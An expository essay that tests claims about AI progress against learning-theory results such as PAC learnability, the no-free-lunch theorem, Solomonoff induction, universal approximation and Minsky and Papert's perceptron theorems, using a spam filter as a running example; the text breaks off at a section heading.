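# Learning-theoretic limits and the growth of AI capabilities

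## What learning theory proves and what a forecast needs

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies how a procedure can use examples to find a rule that works on new cases. E. Mark Gold published a theory of learning languages from sample sentences in 1967. In 1971, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed when observed frequencies can be used to estimate true probabilities, and in 1984 Leslie Valiant defined what it means for a computer to learn something in a reasonable time. The field's results are theorems, and a typical one gives the minimum number of examples needed to learn a certain kind of rule. Another, the universal approximation theorem, shows that large enough neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired.

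Chatbots and most other current AI systems learn from examples too, so people who argue about how far AI will go often cite these theorems to show either that progress must stall or that nothing will stop it. A theorem can settle part of such a dispute, but usually a smaller part than the person citing it thinks.

### A spam filter as a learning problem

*Understanding Machine Learning*, a standard textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, uses spam filtering as an early example. Users mark some messages as spam, and a program has to sort new ones. The crudest program stores every marked message and discards exact copies. It makes no mistakes on old mail but lets through any reworded advertisement. A better program picks out words that appear in spam and discards any new message that contains one.

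Suppose the better program has a list of 20 suspicious words and learns which of them should count. The *target* is the correct division of mail into spam and not spam. The *examples* are messages with their users' labels. The *data distribution* is the probability of each possible message arriving, which anyone can learn about only from the messages themselves. The *hypothesis class* is the set of filters the program can choose from. Here it has one filter for each subset of the list, or 2^20 = 1,048,576 filters. The *loss* is a penalty for mistakes, in the simplest case 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. *Training* is the search through the hypothesis class for a filter with a low average loss on the examples.

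Users care instead about the average loss on future mail. The program that memorises has zero loss on the old mail but a high loss on new mail, and much of learning theory concerns the conditions under which the two losses stay close. The same terms apply to a large language model, which predicts text. Its examples are passages of writing, its hypothesis class is all possible settings of its billions of numerical weights, and its loss is high when it gives a low probability to the word that comes next.

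A learner needs more than examples to generalize to new cases. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David illustrate this with rats and pigeons. Rats avoid a new food if they fall ill after eating it, but in John Garcia's experiments they did not learn to avoid food that was followed by an electric shock, even after repeated trials. B. F. Skinner's pigeons, fed at regular intervals regardless of what they did, came to repeat whatever they had happened to be doing when the food arrived. Unlike the pigeons, which accept any explanation, the rats have a built-in preference for some explanations over others that fit the same experience. Such a preference is called an *inductive bias*. The 20-word list contains one, since no filter in the class can take account of when a message arrives.

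### Seven questions, in order

These questions help establish what a theorem implies for AI. Each comes up in a simpler form in the spam filter example.

1. **Which problems does the theorem cover?** A result about every conceivable way of dividing mail into two piles, including divisions that no person would ever make, may have little bearing on the one division that users want.
2. **Can the system represent the answer?** If "invoice" indicates spam only when the sender is a stranger, no choice from the word list matches the target, however long the training.
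3. **Do the examples determine the answer?** Suppose users report spam and never confirm good mail. The rule "everything is spam" then fits the examples as well as the correct rule does.
4. **How many examples does it take?** Ten marked messages leave a great many of the million filters in the running. Some larger number leaves only filters that are nearly right.
5. **Can feasible computation find the answer?** A computer can try a million filters one after another. A list of 1,000 words allows 2^1000 filters, and no computer will ever try them all. Here a shortcut exists, provided that some filter in the class is perfect: start with every word on the list and strike out each one that turns up in good mail. For richer classes there may be no shortcut.
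6. **What changes if the learner can ask, check and use tools?** A spam filter normally waits for users to mark their mail. It could instead send them doubtful messages to label, or messages of its own making. An AI system that writes a program can run it and see whether it works.
7. **How fast will practice improve?** Here theorems mostly give out, and the evidence consists of measured trends in data, computation and performance.

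### Why one yes does not give the next

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhilin Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, lists three conditions for a trained network to be useful. The hypothesis class must contain a good predictor, the training algorithm must find it, and the predictor it finds must keep working on new data. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

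Zhimin Zhao's *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) makes the separation exact by showing where "there is" and "for every" appear in each definition.

- A problem is *expressible* in a class (the more usual word is representable) if there is a function in the class that gives the right answer for every input.
- It is *computable* if there is a program that always halts and gives the right answer for every input.
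- A class of problems is *learnable*, in the sense known as PAC or "probably approximately correct", if there is a learning algorithm such that, for every target in the class, every data distribution, and every chosen level of error and confidence, there is a number of examples that gets the algorithm to that level.

The order of the phrases is the most important part of these definitions. In the first two, the target is fixed first, and whoever supplies the function or the program may look at it. In the third, the algorithm is fixed first and must work for whichever target and distribution it is given. Exhibiting a perfect spam filter proves that the answer is representable, but not that anyone could have found the filter from a set of labeled emails.

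Zhimin Zhao gives cases where a function has one of the properties but lacks another. The halting problem is to determine, for any computer program, whether it will eventually stop. A correct answer exists for every program, so the function exists, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program computes it.

AES, a cipher widely used on the internet, is a more practical example. A computer with the secret key can encrypt a message instantly. A learner that sees only messages and their encrypted versions has to work out the same rule without the key, and no fast algorithm can do this if the usual assumptions of cryptography hold. A few such pairs are normally enough to determine the key, and a learner with unlimited computation could find it by trying every key. AES therefore meets the conditions on representation, on whether the examples determine the answer and on how many are needed, but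 not the condition on feasible computation.

In the third case, the hypothesis class is every function that a computer can compute. Because it contains the right answer to every computable problem, it is too rich to learn with a guarantee. However many examples a learner has seen, countless programs fit them all but give different answers for the next one. (The class has infinite VC dimension, which means that its functions can label arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way.) Enlarging a class so that it contains the right answer can therefore remove the guarantee of learning it.

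Neural networks have a version of this gap too. In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) prove that some standard training problems have near-optimal neural network solutions that no randomised algorithm can compute with probability better than one half. The theorem does not establish how often engineers encounter such problems.

We can infer something in the other direction. A PAC guarantee of the kind Zhimin Zhao defines assumes that the learner's class contains the answer, and it provides a rule that a computer can run.

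### Kinds of bound

An upper bound is an amount of data or computation proved sufficient for a task, and a lower bound is an amount proved necessary. If the upper bound is ten million examples, ten thousand may still be enough. Only a lower bound can support the claim that AI will run short of data or computation, and it applies only to learners that meet the theorem's conditions.

A worst-case result concerns the hardest target or distribution that the theorem allows, which may never occur in practice. The halting problem is unsolvable in the worst case, yet Zhimin Zhao reports that automated tools in a 2025 software verification competition determined whether each of the 2,057 benchmark programs halts. The worst case does sometimes occur, as when a spammer designs messages to get past a filter.

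An asymptotic claim describes how the error behaves as the number of examples grows without limit, while a finite claim gives the error at a stated number of examples. If the error after n examples is c/n, the asymptotic claim that it shrinks in proportion to 1/n is true whether c is 10 or a million. But the error reaches 1% at 1,000 examples in the first case and at 100 million in the second.

### Two opposite misuses

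The universal approximation theorem concerns only what networks can represent, yet it is the premise of the argument that AI has no ceiling because networks can approximate anything. As *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, the theorem gives neither the number of neurons that a given accuracy requires nor a way to find the right settings for them. Zhilin Zhao adds that if the number grows exponentially, such a theorem can be correct but practically uninformative.

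Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, went further in a September 2024 essay, writing that "humanity discovered an algorithm that could really, truly learn any distribution of data" (quoted in VentureBeat). As a mathematical claim, this is false if the assumptions behind AES hold, because messages paired with their encryptions are also a distribution of data. It is much easier to defend as a summary of the experience that more data and computation kept improving results on the problems people cared about, but that is an observed trend, not a theorem. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, reported the essay's timeline. Two thousand days from the essay's publication end in March 2030, but the approximation theorem gives no reason to expect superintelligence then rather than a century later.

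Some press coverage presents theorems as proof that AI will stall. Landymore's article *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* covers a paper by Vishal and Varin Sikka, but the claim it quotes from the paper is about tasks "beyond a certain complexity". The headline is justified only if functional work lies beyond that complexity, which is a separate question. In *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, Grigoryan (2026) describes pessimists who combine three negative results into a single proof that human-level AI is impossible, and concludes that none of the results rules it out. One is an average over all possible problems, another concerns processes that nobody can predict without simulating them, and the third is a lower bound on the number of examples needed for learning.

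Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue more carefully in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They grant that representation is not the bottleneck, but object that human behaviour comes from complex systems whose future does not repeat the statistics of their past, so the data a machine meets after training never come from the distribution it trained on. If that is right, the standard guarantee does not apply. But a learner without a guarantee can still succeed, as a filter trained on last year's spam often catches this year's. To show that success is impossible, they also need the claim that mathematics cannot adequately model such systems. That claim concerns what science can achieve and is not part of any theorem of learning theory.

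Zhimin Zhao is careful about these distinctions but also slips once, writing that language models "cannot prove mathematical theorems" because proof demands a certainty that statistical approximation cannot give. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Because the checker provided the certainty, the search for the proof did not have to. Zhao's own ranking of tasks by the feedback they offer, which has held up much better than the remark, puts formal proof in the most favourable group.

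### What a forecaster needs

A forecast includes a quantity and a date, for instance that AI systems will do half of some kind of work by 2030. Theorems rarely supply the numbers needed to make such a forecast.

Constants are the most obvious gap between what the theory proves and what a forecast needs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a skill requires a constant times 10^27 operations, that the largest training run today can perform 10^27 operations, and that this limit doubles every year. If the constant is 1, the skill is within reach now. If it is 1,000, the skill is about ten doublings, or ten years, away, and if it is a million, about twenty years. Many proofs leave the constant unstated or give one far from what happens in practice, because the mathematician wanted to know how the required computation grows and didn't need the exact figure.

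The dates in that example came from the doubling time, which depends on chips, budgets and engineering. Learning theory doesn't involve calendar time, so a forecaster has to take the growth rate from measurements and defend the assumption that it will continue.

A forecast also needs the actual distribution of tasks. A worst-case theorem proves that hard cases exist, but not how often they come up in real work. The owner of a spam filter will hardly notice if one message in 10,000 is hard. But suppose a project has 500 steps that all have to be right, and each step independently has a 1% chance of being hard. A system that fails on hard steps would finish only about 0.7% of such projects (0.99^500). To find the proportion of hard cases, somebody has to measure a sample of real work, and the sample goes out of date as people give machines different work.

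## Which problems does the theorem cover? No free lunch and universal learners

Every theorem about learning applies to some collection of targets and data distributions. It may describe a learner's average performance over that collection or its performance on the worst case. If the collection is left out, the conclusion can sound like a fact about AI in general. People often leave it out when they cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Roughly, if every possible target counts equally, all learning algorithms have the same average error on inputs they have not seen.

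### Eight kinds of message

We can check this by hand on a small version of the spam filter. Suppose it looks at only three yes-or-no features of a message: whether it contains the word "invoice", whether it contains a link, and whether the sender is a stranger. That gives 2^3 = 8 kinds of message. Each kind is either spam or good, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible targets. Users have labeled five kinds, all as good, which leaves three kinds unseen and 2^3 = 8 targets that still fit the labels.

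Three learners predict the labels of the three unseen kinds. The first continues the pattern and predicts "good" for all three. The second predicts "spam" for all three because everything so far was good. The third arbitrarily predicts good, spam, good. The table shows how many predictions each learner gets right under each of the eight remaining targets (G for good, S for spam).

| True labels of the unseen kinds | Predicts GGG | Predicts SSS | Predicts GSG |
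| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GGG | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| GGS | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| GSG | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| SGG | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| GSS | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| SGS | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| SSG | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| SSS | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Any other learner would have the same bottom row. Each unseen kind is good in four of the eight targets and spam in the other four, so any prediction about it is right in four of them. The three unseen kinds together give 12 correct predictions across the eight targets, an average of 1.5 per target. The argument doesn't depend on what the five labels were or how the learner used them, so it works for any number of features and examples as long as some inputs remain unseen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, go through a similar case with bowls of oatmeal and then extend it to labels that are partly random.

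The average also implies a worst-case version, which needs no assumption about which targets are likely. A learner that averages 1.5 can't score above 1.5 on every target, so each learner does badly on some target, while another learner that happens to favour exactly that target's labels gets it right. In a theorem of this kind from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook, a learner that sees at most half of the possible inputs has an expected error of at least one quarter on some target, while another learner makes no mistakes on it. The bound is one quarter because at least half the inputs are unseen and, on average over targets, the learner gets half of those wrong.

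### The theorem as an argument against general intelligence

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, used the theorem in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. The essay argues that an AI slightly better than people at designing AI would not quickly improve itself far beyond them. In a passage quoted in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Chollet denies that "general" intelligence exists and cites no free lunch as proof, since no problem-solver can beat random chance across all possible problems. On this view, intelligence makes sense only relative to a specific problem, and humans are specialised in being human just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses.

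*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes a more formal argument. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a relation between an agent, a family of tasks, the probability of each task, a performance measure and a resource budget. Majumdar cites the no free lunch theorem against definitions of AGI as the ability to learn any task from data, then proves that an agent can qualify as AGI under one task distribution and fail to qualify under another. The proof puts all the probability first on a task the agent does well, then on one it does badly. Another theorem shows that if a critic can choose any distribution over a finite list of tasks, an agent can guarantee only the performance it achieves on its worst task.

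These theorems are correct, but they would also apply to a person, since anyone can be made to fail if the examiner may choose any test. Majumdar explicitly does not deny that AI systems are becoming more capable, and it is reasonable to demand that people name the tasks they mean by "general".

The paper also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the task distribution can stop an agent from qualifying as an AGI, but its proof does not establish this. The proof replaces a fraction of the ordinary tasks with one that the agent fails, and that fraction has to be larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and the agent fails on 1%, a change that moves less than four percentage points of probability cannot raise the agent's failure rate above 5%.

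Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the reply to Chollet for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. His main point is that the theorem treats all worlds as equally likely, but we live in one with patterns. Someone who assumed that every sequence of coin flips was equally likely could not learn anything from earlier flips. After 1,000 heads in a row, they would still give tails a 50% chance, because 1,000 heads followed by a tail is exactly as likely as 1,001 heads.

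When the world contains patterns, predictors differ in how many they can learn. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, which is about 67% after 150 heads and 75 tails. It adapts to any bias, and after a couple of hundred flips it does nearly as well as a rule built for that coin. But if the sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles at one third for heads, while a person notices the cycle and predicts almost every flip. Yudkowsky therefore calls the person more general than Laplace's rule. He also calls humans more general than octopuses, because humans have walked on the Moon.

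This reply seems right, but the ranking from narrow to general holds only for worlds like ours, so Chollet is correct that intelligence has to be understood relative to a class of problems. That class may be enormous, though, and the theorem gives no reason to think it is too narrow for an intelligence explosion.

### Whether the world is a uniform draw

Counting every target equally assumes the theorem's conclusion, though it may look like a neutral way to express ignorance. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald report, Rao and colleagues pointed out in 1995 that a universe in which every labeling of unseen cases is equally likely is by definition one where learning is impossible. In the table, the five known labels carry no information about the other three. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many critics tried to show that the real distribution is not uniform, when they should have asked Wolpert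 to justify a uniform one, or any probability distribution over "learning situations".

Wolpert never claimed that all algorithms do equally well in practice, and the 1996 paper explicitly denied it. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the uniform average as a tool for proving results about other distributions. A learner's expected score is the average of its scores on each target, weighted by the target's probability, so it is higher when the learner does well on the more probable targets.

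The same table shows this. If the target GGG has probability one half and the other seven targets share the rest equally, the learner that continues the pattern makes 2.14 correct predictions on average and the contrarian makes 0.86. If SSS has probability one half instead, the two scores swap. Both distributions are non-uniform, yet they favour different learners. Wolpert's best point against his critics is that the real world's non-uniformity does not by itself favour any algorithm, because one must also say which targets are more likely.

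Wolpert's example is cross-validation, a standard way to choose between algorithms by testing each on data held back from training and keeping the best. Anti-cross-validation keeps the worst, and over all targets it beats cross-validation as often as it loses to it. Almost every scientist would still choose cross-validation. Wolpert doesn't object, but he notes that the choice rests on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down.

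A related theorem covers optimisation, where the aim is to find the input with the best value, such as the shortest delivery route. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition under which all methods perform equally well on average when every problem in a set is equally likely. The set has to be closed under permutation, which means that if it contains a problem, it also contains every problem made by shuffling which input gets which value. Route planning doesn't fit this condition, because two routes that differ by one small detour usually have similar lengths, and a random shuffle would destroy that similarity. Igel and Toussaint conclude that problem classes of practical interest are unlikely to meet the condition.

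Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that no free lunch is compatible with textbook proofs that some learning methods are better than others, because most standard methods take two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class chosen by the user. The rule "pick the filter with the fewest mistakes on the examples" can be used with any class. Given enough examples, it is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best filter in whatever class it receives. The opposite rule, picking the filter with the most mistakes, has no such guarantee. No free lunch applies to the combination of method and class. Even without the uniform average, every combination fails on some problem where another would succeed.

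### Which way networks lean

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, looked for evidence on what kinds of patterns real data tend to have and whether neural networks favor the same kinds. They used *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A very short program can produce a million alternating zeros and ones. For a random string, the chance that any program at least 20 bits shorter than the string can produce it is below one in 500,000. So a target drawn uniformly at random nearly always has no pattern to find.

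A network that predicts labels well can be used to compress them, because only its errors need much extra storage. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of two standard image collections, and of most of the real tables they tried, to well below the size that random labels would need. They also turned tables, including records of airline delays, into small pictures with one pixel per column, and trained an image-recognition network on them. The network predicted new rows well, even though the columns of a table have no spatial arrangement.

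Language models had a similar preference. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and the effect was stronger in larger versions. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights produced simple repetitive sequences more often than expected by chance. These models are old and the tests were small, but the results count against the common reading of no free lunch that each problem needs its own specially designed learner.

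Goldblum and colleagues add that even if each problem needed its own learner, a program could choose it instead of a person. The program could compare 100 million candidates on 20,000 held-back examples, and with 99% probability the chosen learner's measured error would be within 3.4 percentage points of its true error.

None of this refutes Wolpert, who regards a preference for simplicity as one more assumption about the world. Goldblum and colleagues provide evidence for that assumption, but the evidence comes from past datasets, and applying it to future ones requires some faith in induction. David Hume made that point in the eighteenth century, and it applies to all of science.

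### Solomonoff's universal predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method that takes the preference for simplicity as far as it will go. Its hypothesis class is every computer program, and its task is to predict the next bit of a sequence. Each program starts with a weight of 2^−L, where L is its length in bits. This is the probability of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit, so a program that is ten bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 of the weight. The probability of seeing data that begin with x is then, in the notation of *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) slightly simplified,

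P(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

To predict the next bit, the method drops every program that has disagreed with the data, then compares the total weight of the remaining programs that continue with 0 with the total weight of those that continue with 1.

If a sequence contains no randomness, the method makes at most L mistakes in predicting it, where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the sequence. The programs' weights add up to at most 1 at the start, given a suitable way of encoding programs. We count a mistake whenever the bit that comes next had no more than half of the surviving weight behind it, so each mistake removes at least half of that weight. The true program never drops out, so the surviving weight never falls below 2^−L and can halve at most L times. If the true program is 1,000 bits long, the method makes at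 most 1,000 mistakes in an infinite sequence, though the argument doesn't establish when they happen.

Solomonoff also proved a bound for random sequences, 14 years after proposing the method, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) give a general form in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*. If a squared distance between the predicted and true probabilities is summed over all steps, the expected total is at most ln(1/w), where w is the starting weight of the true distribution. With w = 2^−L, the bound is about 0.69 L. They compare this to having a teacher, since a learner working alone makes a total error no larger than the number of bits the teacher would need to state the answer. For this reason, the method also comes up in arguments about how little data an ideal learner would need.

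*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) discusses how this guarantee fits with no free lunch. The two are compatible because Solomonoff's weights are far from uniform. If every sequence were equally likely, the method would get half the bits right on average, like any other. The guarantee also requires that some program generates the data, and L depends on the programming language. For any two languages, switching changes L by at most a fixed amount, but that amount could matter when data are scarce.

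The serious problem is that no computer can run the method. To find the weight behind each possible next bit, it would have to determine which programs will ever print another bit, which the halting problem makes impossible in general. As Legg and colleagues explain, a computer can only approach the answer from below. It can run more programs for longer and add their weights as output appears, but it cannot determine how far the current estimate is from the true value.

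If Solomonoff's method could run, it would learn to predict even the output of AES, the cipher from the opening section. Encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with one secret key produces a stream that has a short program, made up of the cipher and a key of at most 256 bits. The method would therefore predict the stream after a limited number of mistakes.

### Legg's theorem: powerful predictors are complex

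Shane Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no simple program that a computer can run comes close to Solomonoff's ideal. This holds even if the program has unlimited time and data, and counts as having learned a sequence when it makes only finitely many mistakes.

For any such predictor, we can build a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong by making each bit the opposite of what it predicts from the previous bits. A program for this sequence needs only the predictor and a few lines to flip each prediction, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn all sequences of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n. Legg also showed that slightly more than n is enough.

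The theorem rules out a short program that learns everything, but not a large program that learns a great deal. A billion 16-bit weights can hold 16 billion bits. A simple predictor can also learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always answers 0 will eventually be right about any sequence that consists of a long random string followed by endless zeros.

Legg also showed that the sequences requiring a complex predictor all take an extremely long time to compute. A single short predictor learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2^n steps to produce. At step n, it runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and predicts using the first one that fits the data. By the 300th bit, 2^n is larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so this covers anything people could simulate in practice. However, the predictor would take even longer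 to run. For any predictor fast enough to use, the flipping construction still produces a sequence the predictor can't learn, and computing that sequence takes barely longer than running the predictor.

Some predictors learn all sequences up to a given complexity n. But when n is above some threshold, which Legg puts on the order of 1,000 bits, a given consistent formal system contains no proof that any particular predictor does this. Legg concluded that work on very general predictors would have to become mainly experimental.

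### From all targets to the tasks people care about

No learner does best on every target, and this applies to people as well as programs if a computer could in principle simulate human learning. Drawing a conclusion from this about legal work or drug design requires a further claim about those tasks. The Ingenia theorem, a published argument that no feasible method can learn human-like behaviour from data, also requires such a claim, and its strength depends on which situations it allows.

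A pessimistic claim has a decent case in a few areas, such as spam filtering. A spammer with a copy of the filter can test each draft on it and send only those that get through. This resembles Legg's construction, and retraining the filter won't help much if the spammer also has a copy of the retraining procedure. But spammers have less freedom than the construction allows, because their messages still have to sell something.

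The evidence suggests that most work people do has patterns that can be learned. If apprentices regularly learn a trade from a few years of experience, then the trade has patterns, and at least one kind of learner has a bias that suits those patterns. This doesn't show that a particular neural network shares that bias, or that any setting of its weights could do the job.

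## Can the system represent the answer?

Even if a task has patterns, a network can learn it only if some setting of its weights gives the right answers. People usually cite the universal approximation theorem to argue that such a setting exists, but the theorem allows the network to be as large as necessary. A real system has a fixed size, a fixed number of layers and limited time to answer, and some of these fixed designs provably can't represent certain answers.

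### The universal approximation theorem

A network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ).

Here x is a list of input numbers. Each of the m hidden units multiplies the inputs by its own weights w, sums the results and an offset b, and applies a fixed function σ, the *activation function*, to the total. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs.

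Suppose σ is continuous and not a polynomial. Then for every continuous function g on a closed, bounded region and every tolerance ε > 0, some number of units m and some choice of weights make f(x) fall within ε of g(x) at every point x of the region.

George Cybenko proved this in 1989 for S-shaped activation functions, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published a similar theorem the same year. In 1993 Moshe Leshno and colleagues showed that polynomials are the only continuous activation functions that fail. A sum of cubic polynomials, for example, is at most cubic, so a network of cubic units can't follow a curve with many bends, however many units it has.

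The number of units comes after the target and the tolerance in the statement, so it may depend on both.

### Ten units or ten billion cells

Sutherland (2025), in *Universal Approximation*, gives a proof for a single input that we can carry out by hand. It uses step units, which output 0 below a threshold and 1 from the threshold upwards. Suppose the target is g(x) = x²/2 for x between 0 and 1, and the tolerance is 0.1. Ten units have thresholds at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, and each adds the amount the target has grown since the previous threshold. At x = 0.35, the units at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are on and add up to g(0.3) = 0.045, while the true value is about 0.061. The error never exceeds 0.1, because the target's slope is at most 1 and x is never more than 0.1 past the nearest threshold below it. For a target with slope at most M and a tolerance of ε, this method needs M/ε units, rounded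 up.

With ten inputs, the intervals become cells of a ten-dimensional grid. If changing every input by at most 0.1 changes the target by at most 0.1, then cells of side 0.1 are small enough, and there are 10^10 of them. If we use the target's value at the centre of each cell instead of at a corner, the cells can be twice as wide, which reduces the number to 5^10, or about 10 million. But with 100 inputs, we would need about 10^70 of even these wider cells.

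No construction avoids this growth for every target, as a counting argument shows. Divide the ten-dimensional cube into 4^10 cells of side 0.25, and give each cell either a bump with a peak of 0.125 at its centre or a dip to −0.125. All these targets stay within the slope limit. Any two that differ in a cell are 0.25 apart at its centre, so no network can be within 0.1 of both. There are 2^(4^10) such targets, so specifying the right network takes at least 4^10 bits, or about a million. With 20 inputs it takes about a trillion bits, nearly 70 times what a billion 16-bit weights can hold.

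### When structure or depth keeps the network small

Nearly all of those bumpy targets are patternless, like the random labelings in the no-free-lunch theorem. A target with structure can require far fewer units. Suppose it is the average of ten functions, each of which depends on one input and has slope at most 1. Ten units can approximate each function to within 0.1, so the average of the ten approximations is also within 0.1 of the target. This takes 100 units in total, compared with 10 billion cells without that structure.

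Extra layers help when the target function repeats an operation. For example, a layer of two ReLU units can compute a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. ReLU is a common activation function that outputs 0 for negative totals and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each further layer that applies the same function doubles the number of peaks, so twenty layers, with 40 units in all, produce a zigzag of 2^20, or about a million, straight pieces. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU unit adds at most one bend, so the same zigzag takes about a million units. Matus Telgarsky used such zigzags to prove that depth can save exponentially many units.

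The zigzag is artificial, but computer programs also work by repeating simple operations. According to Sutherland, if a program computes a yes-or-no function in at most T steps, then a network of size proportional to T² can compute it too. Networks therefore need exponential size only for functions that no fast program computes. I put more weight on this result than on universal approximation when judging whether networks can represent ordinary skilled work, since much of that work seems to consist of procedures that people carry out in a reasonable time.

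### What the theorem leaves out

The step construction gets its weights by evaluating the target at ten chosen points. A learner can't do this because it has only the examples it receives. Even for a single ReLU unit, finding the weights with the smallest squared error is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

Sutherland shows that any class with the universal approximation property has infinite VC dimension, so no PAC guarantee of learning from finite data covers the whole class. The same problem arose for the class of all computable functions. Decision trees, which classify an input by a series of simple questions, are universal in much the same sense, but few people cite that as a reason to expect them to become superintelligent.

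The theorem also covers only a bounded region. Beyond x = 0.9, every unit in the step network for x²/2 is on, so the output stays at 0.405, even though the true value at x = 10 is 50. Landgrebe and Smith object to using universal approximation as an argument for artificial general intelligence, starting from a related gap between the training data and the inputs a machine later receives.

Another difficulty is that the theorem concerns real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2025) proves that no algorithm can recover every real-valued network exactly from a finite set of its inputs and outputs, even when the network's weights are computable. It also shows that if two classes of input touch, no algorithm can classify every input correctly. A program reads only finitely many digits before it answers,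 which isn't enough to determine which class an input exactly on the boundary belongs to.

These limits matter little in practice. Boche and colleagues show that an algorithm can match the training data to any chosen accuracy, and that the obstacle disappears when inputs and weights take only finitely many values, as they do on every digital chip. An algorithm could then, in principle, try every setting. Rounding remains a concern, because no general algorithm can determine which rounded values faithfully represent the original real-valued problem.

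### The perceptron episode

The best-known dispute about what networks can represent concerns the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. The Mark I version had a 20-by-20 grid of light sensors and 512 "association units", each connected to at most 40 sensors. Training changed only the weights between these units and the outputs. In 1958 *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy, which funded the work, expected later machines to walk, talk and be conscious.

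Rosenblatt and colleagues proved that if some setting of the adjustable weights gives the right answers, the training procedure finds one after finitely many corrections. That left the question of which answers a machine with a single trained layer could represent, which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert addressed in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

The simplest function that a single threshold unit cannot represent is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Such a unit fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold t. To represent exclusive-or, it must stay off when both inputs are off, so t is at least 0. It must fire when either input is on alone, so each weight exceeds t. With both inputs on, the sum is then more than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit fires when it should not.

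Minsky and Papert's theorem on parity, the question of whether an odd number of sensors is lit, extends this to machines with association units:

1. Suppose no association unit receives more than k sensors, and the machine always answers correctly.
2. Parity depends only on how many sensors are lit. We can therefore average the machine's total over all rearrangements of the sensors, and the average still has the right sign.
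3. This average is a polynomial of degree at most k in the number of lit sensors.
4. As that number goes from 0 to 400, the right answer changes 400 times, so the polynomial must cross zero at least 400 times. Its degree, and hence k, is at least 400.

At least one unit would have to receive input from the entire grid, ten times the Mark I's maximum. Minsky and Papert also proved that telling whether a figure is in one piece requires units with more and more connections as the grid grows.

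Adding a layer lets the network compute exclusive-or. A hidden unit that fires only when both inputs are on connects to the output unit with a weight of −2, which cancels the two inputs' contributions of 1 each. To compute parity on 400 sensors, 399 of these circuits arranged in nine levels are enough, and each needs only two inputs.

Researchers knew in the 1960s that networks with more layers could represent more, but they didn't know how to train them. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford tried and failed, then moved on to adaptive antennas. Another group, at the Stanford Research Institute, turned to robots programmed with explicit symbols. Both changes came around 1965, before *Perceptrons* appeared, so the popular story that the book killed the field is too simple. Minsky and Papert did want to influence funding, though. Papert later retold the episode as a fairy tale in *One AI or Many?*,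 published on Daily Papert. In it, two sister sciences compete for military research money, and Minsky and Papert are the huntsman sent to kill one of them.

The book's 1969 theorems remain true of the machines they describe, but its discouraging view of networks with many trained layers was unproven. Minsky and Papert called it an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to such networks would be "sterile", and invited others to test it. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for adjusting the weights in every layer, and showed that it could learn exclusive-or. In their 1988 edition, Minsky and Papert wrongly predicted that networks trained this way would fail to scale up.

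### A transformer that answers at once

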